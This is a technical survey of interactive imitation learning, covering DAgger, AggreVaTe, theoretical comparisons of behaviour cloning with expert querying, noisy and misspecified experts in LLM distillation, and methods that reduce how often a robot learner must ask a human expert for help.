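DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

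Their alternative, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"), records the cost of each action it tries. For each example, the learner runs its policy up to a random step, tries an action there, and gives control to the expert for the rest of the task. The label is the total cost from that step on. The next policy trains on all such examples to choose actions after which the expert could finish at low cost. An action that sends the car over the cliff gets a very high cost because even the expert cannot save the car.

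This matters when the learner cannot match the expert everywhere and has to choose which mistakes to make. For example, one coding agent might disagree with the expert five times per run over style, at a cost of 0.01 each time, for an expected extra cost of 0.05 per run. Another might disagree only once every two runs, but by deleting something important at a cost of 5, for an expected extra cost of 2.5 per run. DAgger would prefer the second agent because it disagrees less often. If the learner could copy the expert perfectly, the two methods would agree.

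*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that DAgger is a special case of AggreVaTe. If the cost of each step is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, the expert has no future cost, so AggreVaTe minimises only the immediate disagreement. With real task costs, the learner can outperform the expert if its class contains a policy that improves on the expert's choices in the states the learner visits.

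AggreVaTe needs a measurable cost, and each run yields only one example, whereas DAgger gets one from every state, or 50 per run for the coding agent. The expert must also carry out about half of each run on average. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. In tasks such as handwriting recognition, a program can often calculate the expert's remaining cost directly, which avoids most of this extra work.

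An expert who is much better than the learner can also mislead it. Suppose the learner can take a short road between two cliffs or a long, safe one. The expert can drive the short road, but no policy in the learner's class can. Because the expert's remaining cost is always lower on the short road, AggreVaTe trains the learner to take it, and the learner eventually drives off a cliff. Ross and Bagnell describe a variant in which the expert drives first and the learner finishes, so that the costs are the learner's own. However, its guarantee is weak if a good policy for the learner would visit places the expert never goes, such as the long road.

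### What DAgger demands

DAgger has to let a poor policy act, so the drone's pilot sometimes took over. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds with these interventions as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

The expert must also name the right action in any state the learner reaches, which is easier for a planner than for a person who is not in control. The standard analysis assumes the expert's answers are right, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) treats noisy answers as a separate problem.

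Even perfect answers may not be enough if the learner's class of policies is too limited. Fitting the awkward positions that a failing robot gets into can leave too little capacity for the ordinary path. Laskey and colleagues prove that on some problems, learning from plain demonstrations converges to the best policy, while DAgger can converge to a worse one. The no-regret guarantee still holds in these cases because it only compares the learner with the best policy on the data that DAgger collected.

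Finally, the expert has to return every round. With a few runs per round, the worst-case theory requires a number of rounds proportional to H², although the game experiments used 20 and the drone only 3. At five decisions a second, 20 laps of Super Tux Kart took the human player a little over an hour. The planner in Super Mario Bros. supplied 100,000 answers. Methods that query the expert only in selected states can reduce the number of answers needed, but they still need an expert available to answer.

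## When does asking the expert beat recorded demonstrations?

DAgger's bound of μHε looks much better than behaviour cloning's H²ε, but neither bound shows how many expert answers are needed to reach the error rate ε. Five papers published since 2024 study this question, and they appear to disagree about whether asking the expert helps at all. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how to count the expert's effort, whether the learner can represent the expert's policy, and whether the expert makes mistakes.

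### Paying per run

Foster and colleagues compare offline and online learners given the same number of runs, n. The offline learner receives n recordings of the expert, while the online learner performs n runs of its own and gets the expert's action in every state it visits. In their main result, the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy (the realizable case), and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. For a coding agent whose fix either passes the tests or fails, R is 1. If every step can earn up to 1, R is H, the number of steps in a run.

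Cloning with the log loss, as in supervised fine-tuning, then falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear. With a million policies and δ = 5%, the bound is about 140R/n. So 1,400 recordings bring the coding agent's success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether a task takes 50 turns or 5,000. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the scaling matters here and the absolute numbers do not.

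The older argument loses a factor of H because it measures errors per step. It shows that n recordings reduce ε to about log|Π|/n, then multiplies by RH. At the fork in the road, the learner took the wrong turn in 5% of runs, but ε was only 0.1% because the fork was one state in 50. The recordings provide evidence about the 5% itself. A policy that turns right 5% of the time gives each recorded left turn a probability of 0.95, so 100 recordings are only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, as likely under this policy as under the expert's. Log-loss training therefore does not select that policy.

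The proof works with whole runs throughout:

1. The log loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions in a run. The environment's responses contribute a term that is the same for every policy. Training therefore picks the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most likely.
2. Let P(run) and Q(run) be the probabilities of a run under the learner and the expert. The squared Hellinger distance between them is Σ(√P(run) − √Q(run))², which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. Standard theory for this kind of fitting keeps it below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.
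3. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. With a deterministic expert, ρ is at most four times the squared distance.
4. It makes no difference to ρ who is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. This step avoids the penalty for covariate shift.
5. A run without any disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and any other run loses at most R. The shortfall is at most Rρ.

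This bound, like the older one, is useless for continuous actions because the learner never exactly reproduces an expert's run. It is therefore consistent with the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found.

Online methods cannot improve on the bound in general. For every method, online or offline, Foster and colleagues construct a task with R = H and μ = 1 on which the method falls short of the expert by at least a constant times H/n. A task with two states shows why. Suppose each run has a 1/n chance of starting in a rare state and staying there for all H steps, and each wrong action there loses 1 unit of reward. After n runs, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen the rare state. It then has to guess the right action, and a wrong guess loses H units over the run. The learner can't reach the rare state sooner by acting differently, so being able to ask the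 expert there helps little.

Asking the expert helps if each step has its own policy, as in forward training. A recording then contains only one example for each of the H policies. For this case, Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of DAgger has a bound smaller than cloning's by a factor of R/μ, up to logarithms. With R = 50 and μ = 1, that means about 50 times fewer runs. However, nearly all practical work shares parameters across steps.

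If the expert acts randomly, every learner's shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, at a rate that also depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. In the worst case with R = H, a learner needs a number of runs proportional to H², even with online access.

The experiments used experts trained by reinforcement learning in the walking simulation Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider. Foster and colleagues varied the task length and rescaled the reward so that R stayed the same. For a given number of recordings, the shortfall in Walker2d did not depend on the task length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the task got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. These tests support the prediction about H. But longer recordings contain more labelled steps, so the number of labels grew with the task length even when the number of recordings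 was fixed.

### Paying per answer

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead of runs. They count a label in a recording as 1 unit of expert effort and an answer to a query as C units. They expect C to be at least 1, because an expert who is already doing the task supplies labels along the way, while a query interrupts the expert's other work.

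Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per run. The learner runs its current policy, picks one state from that run at random, asks for the expert's action there, and updates the policy. After N questions, training ends, and the finished learner picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end of that run. The expert is again deterministic and realizable. Leaving out constants and the term for δ, the shortfall is at most

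μH log|Π| / N

The same money would buy CN/H recordings, and cloning from them has a bound of RH log|Π|/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ.

The coding agent has 50 turns and R = 1. If no single wrong turn lowers the expert's chance of still fixing the bug by more than 10 percentage points, μ is 0.1 and R/μ is 10. With a budget of 50,000 offline labels, or 1,000 recordings, and a class of a million policies, cloning's bound is 1.4 percentage points.

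| Cost of a query (C) | Queries the budget buys | STAGGER's bound, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 16,667 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1,667 | 4.1 |

A programmer who has to read 29 turns before answering could easily cost more than ten times as much as one who is already working on the bug. If the expert is a stronger model, the difference should be smaller, since it has to process the earlier turns either way. If one wrong turn can ruin the project beyond repair, μ is 1 and asking the expert has no advantage over recorded demonstrations, however little each answer costs.

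STAGGER saves expert labels by spreading its questions over many runs. In the two-state task, all H labels from one run are identical, so one is as informative as all H. STAGGER asks for only one label per run, so it needs a fresh run for every question. Li and Zhang treat those runs as free, which is nearly true in a simulator. With a real robot, 50,000 runs could cost more than the expert.

The experiments tested STAGGER on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with runs of 1,000 steps. When both kinds of label cost the same, STAGGER did better than cloning and its results varied less. It matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, and on Walker2D it still seemed worthwhile at C = 3. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier. The comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage, though, because the experiment revealed its labels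 one by one, finishing each recording before starting the next. In a later test, for example, the 400-label budget for Ant and Hopper covered less than half of one recording, while 400 STAGGER labels come from 400 different runs. The theory also assumes discrete actions, but these robots have continuous ones.

### Recordings first, questions later

Most projects have some recordings before they start asking the expert questions. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of the guarantees for learning from recordings alone and for STAGGER alone, although the part for recordings can be weaker if policies share parameters across steps.

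On some tasks, combining recorded demonstrations with questions to the expert works far better than either alone. In one example, an expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the car lands on a safe slope by chance, and the expert drives straight back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know the way out stays until the end.

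Cloning learns the cliff edge quickly, but the slope has many states that rarely appear in the recordings. The learner eventually makes a mistake there and gets stuck in the rest area, which the expert never enters. STAGGER learns about the edge very slowly because its early policies keep driving off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings, gets stuck in the rest area once, and asks the expert how to leave. If S is the number of states, its total cost is of order S + C. Cloning can incur a cost of order HS, and STAGGER one of order HSC, and both still lose a large part of the reward.

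In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and runs of 100 steps, cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER did much better than both other methods when it started with 800 recorded labels, but with only 200 it had to explore the edge first.

The results were less dramatic in the robot tests. At C = 1, WARM-STAGGER roughly matched STAGGER, except on Ant, where it did better. At C = 2, it did best on all four tasks when the right share of the budget went to recordings. Li and Zhang tried shares of an eighth, a quarter and a half, and a new project would not know in advance which one to choose.

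### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Everything so far assumes that some policy in the learner's class acts exactly like the expert. A small language model that learns from a large one probably cannot match it exactly. The setting is then misspecified, and the guarantee for log-loss cloning fails.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the learner's error with the same distance between whole runs. Let d be the squared distance from the expert to the closest policy in the class. On some problems with runs of H steps, cloning with the log loss returns a policy whose squared distance from the expert is about Hd, up to constant factors and capped at the largest possible value. With d = 0.001, that is about 0.05 for 50 steps, and for 1,000 steps the learner's runs may have little in common with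 the expert's. This is another form of compounding error, and more recordings do not remove it.

The result can be even worse when an otherwise excellent policy gives probability 0 to a typo that the expert made once. Its log loss is then infinite, so training ranks it below any policy that allows the typo, however bad that policy is otherwise. Rohatgi and colleagues bring the factor back to roughly H by smoothing the loss, which requires the expert's probabilities at each step.

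They also prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step can guarantee a factor better than order H on every problem. This includes the objectives of standard online methods, so asking the expert as DAgger does will not remove the penalty. The recordings do contain enough information to avoid it. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics (unrelated to the ρ above), gets within a constant factor of d from recordings alone, but it requires solving a nested optimisation problem that is impractical for large models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show that for a simple class of models no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant. The obstacle is computational, and more answers from the expert would not obviously help with it.

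Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that distance to the expert is the wrong target. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has nearly 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its outputs. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the distributions of the two models' response lengths alone differed by at least 30%, on a scale where 100% means no overlap, and the student used the word "wait" at a very different rate. Most of the distance had to do with style, since the student's accuracy was only 5.5 points lower.

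If the goal is reward, interaction can help even when H is 1 and errors cannot compound. The proof uses a task with three possible answers to each prompt. The first answer is correct, and the expert gives it with probability 1 − p, but no policy in the student's class can produce it. One of the other two is also correct, depending on the prompt, and the expert gives it with probability p. The expert never gives the wrong answer.

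If the expert gives the one answer a student could use only 1% of the time (p = 1%), the student needs 100 recordings of a prompt for a 63% chance of seeing that answer. For 1,000 equally common prompts, that is about 100,000 recordings. An online student can instead propose one of its own two answers and ask how likely the expert is to give it. The reply is either 1% or 0, which tells the student which of the two to use, so one question per prompt is enough, or 1,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with N recordings, every offline method falls short on some such task by at least a constant times log|Π|/(pN), up to a ceiling.

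The example also shows why the ρ-estimator does not help here. The best student policy has a squared distance of 1.8 from the expert, and the worst has 2. A guarantee to come within a constant factor of the best distance is useless if the factor is large enough to allow the worst policy too.

However, this advantage depends on the kind of feedback. When H is 1, the learner's choices don't affect which prompts it sees. An expert who replied with an action, as in DAgger, would give the first answer 99% of the time, just as in the recordings. The learner gains because it can ask for the probability of an answer that the expert rarely gives. Many language models can supply such probabilities, but people cannot.

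A good expert's scores are not always useful, either. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's score for a response into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder, which covers preferences about style or length. Online training works if the remainder does not favour bad policies among those the student can represent. In their illustration, the expert aims at the point (−2, 2), the reward is 1 for landing above the horizontal axis, and each student gets as close to the expert as it can. A student who can only move up and down ends up at (0, 2) and succeeds 98% of the time, while one confined to the diagonal ends up at (0, 0) and succeeds half the time.

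Teachers for language models differ in the same way. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 25.0% on AIME before on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own outputs, scored by a teacher. Distillation raised its score to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, Skywork-OR1-Math, and to 27.1% with another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The team estimated the mismatch between score and reward for each teacher and found it was smaller for Skywork-OR1-Math. But the estimate uses checkpoints from the finished training runs, so it can't be used to choose a teacher before training.

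The same paper tests the realizable case, in which the student can represent the teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on number puzzles or mathematics problems, then used it to teach a copy of the model it had started from, so teacher and student differed only in their weights. Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs matched the teacher's accuracy on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from an expert outside the student's class, such as a much larger DeepSeek model, fine-tuning fell well short of the expert. It also lowered the student's score on a broad test of general knowledge by over 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 with the realizable teacher.

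This result agrees with the theory, but the experiment changed more than one thing at once. A teacher that started from the student's own weights also writes in a style similar to the student's, which may make it easier to copy for reasons other than realizability. The comparison also did not include on-policy distillation from the larger model, so it shows where recorded demonstrations fail but not that asking the expert would have helped.

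### When the expert makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, whose title is a reply to Foster and colleagues, keeps the realizable setting but makes the expert noisy. At each step the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy actions but has to match the noise-free expert. This differs from adding noise to demonstrations on purpose, where the recording contains the expert's intended action.

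Even if the learner knows q and the noise distribution, the offline bound for a deterministic expert grows by a factor of (1 − q)^−(H+2). For q = 5%:

| H | Recordings without a single error | Factor (1 − q)^−(H+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7% | 14 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 187 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ % | 2 × 10²² |

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that no offline method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, where the number of recordings must grow at least as fast as q(1 − q)^−(H+1). For q = 5%, this expression is about 9 at H = 100 and 10²¹ at H = 1,000. The noise is harmless only if q is well below 1/H.

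The hard case for recorded demonstrations is a chain of steps where any wrong action leads to a dead end and two candidate policies differ only at the last step. With 100 steps, only about one noisy recording in 160 reaches the last step, and the rest can't distinguish the policies. An online learner can follow the chain without the noise and ask the expert at the last step. The expert's answer may also be wrong, but repeating this a few times is enough to identify the right policy.

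In general, the paper's online method needs a number of rounds that grows like H², and growth at least proportional to H is unavoidable. For a deterministic expert, the dependence on H disappears even if the learner does not know the noise, provided that mistakes are not too frequent and are not all the same wrong action. If an expert took the same wrong action 60% of the time, nobody could tell from the answers which action was intended.

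The first test of the theory was to add 31 digits modulo 7, writing down each running sum. Each of the teacher's sums was replaced by a random digit with probability 0.2, and everything after the first wrong sum was random. Only about 0.3% of recordings were free of errors. Cloning learned nothing useful from 3 million recordings, while the paper's own online method, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues would predict.

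Online access alone was not enough, because two standard forms of on-policy distillation also failed. They let the student sample its tokens at random, which adds errors, and in this test the teacher's answers became useless after any error. NAIL has the student write its most likely token each time, which keeps it on the correct path for longer, where the teacher's answers are still useful. The test is deliberately harsh, since a real teacher can often recover from a student's error. In shorter or less noisy versions of the task, a little noise sometimes sped up cloning, perhaps because the recordings then covered more situations.

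The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. The teacher's accuracy fell from 60% to 0%, and much of its output was gibberish. Students trained by cloning or standard distillation solved no problems. NAIL still improved on the student's original 9% accuracy, though the paper's main text reports this for only one of its two versions and the appendix reports it for both. A student can learn from a teacher that gets every answer wrong because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the right token can still be the most likely one at each step.

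With the teacher at temperature 1, all the online methods beat cloning by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40%. But the student is much smaller than its teacher, so the gap may come from misspecification rather than noise.

### Two explanations for one observation

In practice, on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misspecification, meaning that the student cannot represent the teacher. But *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* cites reports of the same advantage when the teacher is a model trained with reinforcement learning that has the same architecture as the student. Misspecification cannot explain those cases, but noise in the teacher's output might.

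Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of teacher and found no advantage. The two results are compatible if Zhang's teachers made few random errors. They also judged students against the teacher's actual performance, which a student can match by copying the teacher's mistakes at the same rate. The noise theory is about students that should do better than their teacher.

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary the two causes independently. It could use one student and two equally accurate teachers, one trained from the student's starting weights and the other too large for the student to represent. It would replace a known share q of each teacher's tokens with wrong ones, starting at q = 0, on tasks of several lengths H. Both training methods should get the same number of teacher tokens and the same access to the teacher's probabilities, so that the online learner does not benefit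 from richer feedback. If misspecification is the cause, the large teacher should produce a gap even at q = 0 and on short tasks. If noise is the cause, the gap should also appear with the small teacher and widen as q and H grow.

An easier test would keep existing teachers but clean their recordings by sampling at a lower temperature and discarding runs with wrong answers. If fine-tuning then catches up with on-policy distillation, noise probably caused the gap. The evidence so far suggests that both mechanisms are real, since noise alone produced a gap on the digit sums and the three-answer task proves that misspecification alone can produce one. How much each contributes in ordinary training depends on how noisy real teachers are, which neither paper measures.

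| Condition | Does asking the expert help? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable expert, shared parameters, cost per run | Not in the worst case | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, but a separate policy for each step | Yes, by a factor of up to R/μ | Foster and colleagues |
| Deterministic, realizable expert, cost per labelled state | Yes, if a query costs much less than R/μ offline labels | Li and Zhang |
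| Recordings cover the usual path but not the way back to it | Yes, a few questions after cloning can be enough | Li and Zhang |
| Misspecified, and the aim is to match the expert's runs | Not with the usual step-by-step losses | Rohatgi and colleagues |
| Misspecified, and the aim is reward | Yes, if the expert can score the learner's answers and the scores fit the reward | Zhang and colleagues |
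| Noisy expert, and the aim is to match the clean one | Yes, the cost grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially | *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* |

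## How can a learner ask the expert less often?

STAGGER queries the expert about randomly chosen states. Once a learner agrees with the expert in 95% of the states it reaches, 19 out of 20 queries only confirm what it already does. Most of them would be unnecessary if the learner, or somebody watching it, could identify the states where it makes mistakes.

The number of questions is only part of the cost. An expert who has to help a robot must stop other work, take over the controls and understand the situation first. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore measure the burden on the expert in time:

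burden = interruptions × time lost per interruption + expert actions

Suppose each interruption adds a delay as long as 30 actions. Collecting 20 labels then takes the time of 320 actions if the learner interrupts the expert ten times for two actions each, but only 80 if it interrupts twice for ten actions each.

### The learner decides

SafeDAgger uses a second network to predict where the learner will disagree with the expert. During training, the learner drives while the network predicts "safe", and the expert drives otherwise. The expert labels only the states predicted to be unsafe, and only those states join the training data. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) tested the method in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. Steering commands ran from −1 to 1, and a state counted as unsafe if the learner's command differed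 from the expert's by more than 0.05, as it did in about 22% of the initial examples.

Zhang and Cho gave SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger the same number of new examples, 70,000 over three rounds. DAgger drew its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round. SafeDAgger learned faster, and after the third round its learner drove every test lap without leaving the track. The choice of states therefore mattered, but the expert was a program that labels instantly, so the experiment is weak evidence about the burden on a human driver.

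A single threshold can make control flip back and forth when the prediction hovers around it, so LazyDAgger uses two. The expert takes over when the predicted disagreement exceeds the higher threshold, and gives control back only when the actual disagreement, which the robot can measure while the expert is acting, falls below the lower one. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions. On three simulated robots, it needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In a test with a real robot that smoothed and folded cloth, with help available but no further training, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for SafeDAgger. It switched 21 times instead of 53, but used 43 human actions instead of 34.

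*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) also measures the learner's uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same task and uses the variance of their proposed actions as the measure. The learner may act only if this variance is low and the networks' average action is close to the expert's. On a simulated pendulum, the closeness test alone let the learner act in scattered regions where it agreed with the expert by chance, while the variance test kept it near familiar states. The rule was designed for safety, and it saves few questions because it needs the expert's action for comparison. But a learner can compute its uncertainty without asking the expert, so later methods use it to decide when to ask.

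Doubt misses states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a robot has to fit a ring over a peg. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add an estimate of risk. In state s, the robot asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s) > β

Novelty is the variance of the actions that an ensemble proposes. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from here, with later success counting for slightly less. The user sets a budget, such as requests in 1% of steps, and the program picks δ and β so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each of them. Suppose this gives δ = 0.30 and β = 0.60. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

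| State | Novelty | Risk | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moving through open space | 0.02 | 0.10 | No |
| Ring has rolled to an unfamiliar spot | 0.45 | 0.20 | Yes, because of novelty |
| Ring wedged against the peg | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes, because of risk |
| Gripper about to close beside the ring, but every network expects success | 0.03 | 0.15 | No, although it should |

The human then keeps control until the risk is below its median and the robot's proposed action is closer than average to the human's. In the ring-and-peg simulation, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The total is nearly twice the 1% budget because each threshold uses the whole budget.

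The same experiment compared four methods over 10,000 training steps. The counts are averages per successful training run, and the last column is the success rate without help after training.

| Method | Interruptions | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (the human decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

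Behaviour cloning with a similar amount of extra data reached 24%. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the expert least often but used more than twice as many human actions as any other method, which may explain part of its success. By the burden formula, it burdens the expert less than LazyDAgger only if an interruption adds at least as much time as about 52 actions.

All these rules rely on models that change as the learner trains. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the boundary before training. It uses the expert's runs to calculate a "tube", a region for each moment of the task that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. The expert takes over when the learner gets too far from the centre of the tube. The table gives the average number of switches before the learner solved each simulated task, and its final reward.

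| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 242 / 8,013 | 220 / 8,066 | 187 / 7,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 536 / 10,197 | 109 / 10,790 | 84 / 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 / 8,651 | 0 / 8,666 | 0 / 9,360 |
| Pendulum | 1,426 / 1,000 | 284 / 1,000 | 32 / 1,000 |

TubeDAgger had the fewest switches, or tied for the fewest, on every task, but its reward was lower on Ant and HalfCheetah. It is also unclear how much the method reduces switching, because the paper's appendix gives different counts, such as 10 switches on Ant instead of 187. The method still needs tuning. In one version, HalfCheetah's reward was 7,338 when the expert took over at 80% of the tube's radius and handed back control at 50%. With limits of 100% and 90%, the reward was −340.

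### The person decides

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a driver watches the learner and takes the wheel when they see trouble. The driver steers back to safety, then presses a button to return control. Only the driver's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. Taking over suits people better than labelling because they feel the effect of each command and nobody else is steering at the same time. In simulated driving tests by Kelly and colleagues, learners trained this way improved faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or extra demonstrations, measured by how often they left the road or hit something.

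Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's doubt. They recorded this doubt, measured with an ensemble, each time the driver stepped in, and averaged the last quarter of the values. A later system could use the threshold to hand over control automatically.

The drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time and react quickly. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session when the participants had to watch all three and decide when to step in, and 9.2 when ThriftyDAgger's rule determined when the robots asked for help. With the rule, participants also stepped in less often, 7.9 times instead of 10.6, and could play a card-matching game in between.

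Takeovers give a biased picture of the learner's mistakes, since they happen only where the person noticed a problem and thought it worth correcting. The learner's other actions can't all be counted as approved, because some of them are mistakes the person missed or let pass. Suppose 5% of the learner's actions are wrong, and the watcher catches 60% of these and never steps in without reason. An action that passes without a takeover still has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the watcher is busy with other robots and catches only 20%, the chance is about 4%, barely below the original 5%, so the lack of a takeover is hardly any evidence of approval.

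HG-DAgger avoids that error because it does not label the unchallenged actions as correct, but its data still leave out whatever the watcher missed. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes another bias, caused by long takeovers. A person in control for a long stretch may move the system far from the states the learner would reach. The recordings then become more like ordinary demonstrations, with the same covariate shift.

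### When to take over

Even a takeover that rescues the task can be poor training data. Much of the recording repeats what the learner can already do if the expert takes over too early, and the first part is spent undoing a mistake if the expert takes over too late. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated task with a drawer and an object in an unfamiliar position. It trained copies of one policy on takeovers at six different steps, with the same number of expert actions for each. The copy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, and the copy trained on takeovers at step 80 succeeded 78% of the time.

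With TimelyDAgger, the robot requests help when its model's internal features differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. TimelyDAgger adjusts the threshold for this difference after each expert takeover. It lowers the threshold if the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, since the request came late, and raises it if the robot would have acted as the expert did, since the request came early.

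Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of collecting the same number of expert actions, over 15 combinations of task and model. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13. Takeovers after a visible failure did worse than complete demonstrations in 12, which suggests that waiting for a failure can waste much of the expert's effort. However, a fixed rule and a program produced these "human" takeovers, and real people may notice a coming failure sooner. When a real robot plugged in a cable, human takeovers beat complete demonstrations, and TimelyDAgger did best. These robot results are weaker evidence than the simulations because they come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method.

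In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use a separate model to estimate from the robot's camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply or stops rising for a while. They used the same settings for every task and compared the method with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, which asks for help when the learner's own model scores its action as unusual. In four tasks on a real arm, a person supplied the corrections, and each method was allowed the same number of expert actions. The table shows the percentage of 20 test runs that succeeded without help, before and after two rounds of training.

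| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Over all 80 runs, successes rose from 39 to 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. A 10-point difference on one task is only two runs, so the totals are more informative than the results for individual tasks. Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger also interrupted many runs that were going well, which used human effort on states where the robot needed no correction.

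### Asking with a guarantee

These rules come with no useful limit on the number of questions. Selective sampling, a method from learning theory, has one even when the expert's answers are noisy. The learner estimates how likely the expert is to choose each action, and asks only if the estimate is too uncertain to show which action is best. The number of answers it needs depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the expert's most likely action and the next. If the expert picks left 90% of the time and right 10%, a few answers are enough to show that left is best, but at 51% and 49% it takes thousands.

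*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds both the learner's regret and its number of queries. Both bounds depend on how often the best policy visits states with a small margin, so difficult states that only a worse policy would reach don't count. The bound on queries also depends on the eluder dimension of the learner's models, which is roughly how many times answers in earlier states can fail to determine the answer in a new one. This dimension can be very large for flexible models such as neural networks.

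Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop another common assumption, that the task can restart after a failure. Their learner has a list of possible models of the expert and gives each one a prior weight. It updates the weights whenever the expert acts. At each step it then does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
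2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Choose an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, let the expert act instead.

Suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to the expert going left and 0.1 to the expert going right, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, the learner would never ask.

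Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions, and w the prior weight of the true model of the expert. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum covers all future steps, so the probability of asking must approach zero, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the learner would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

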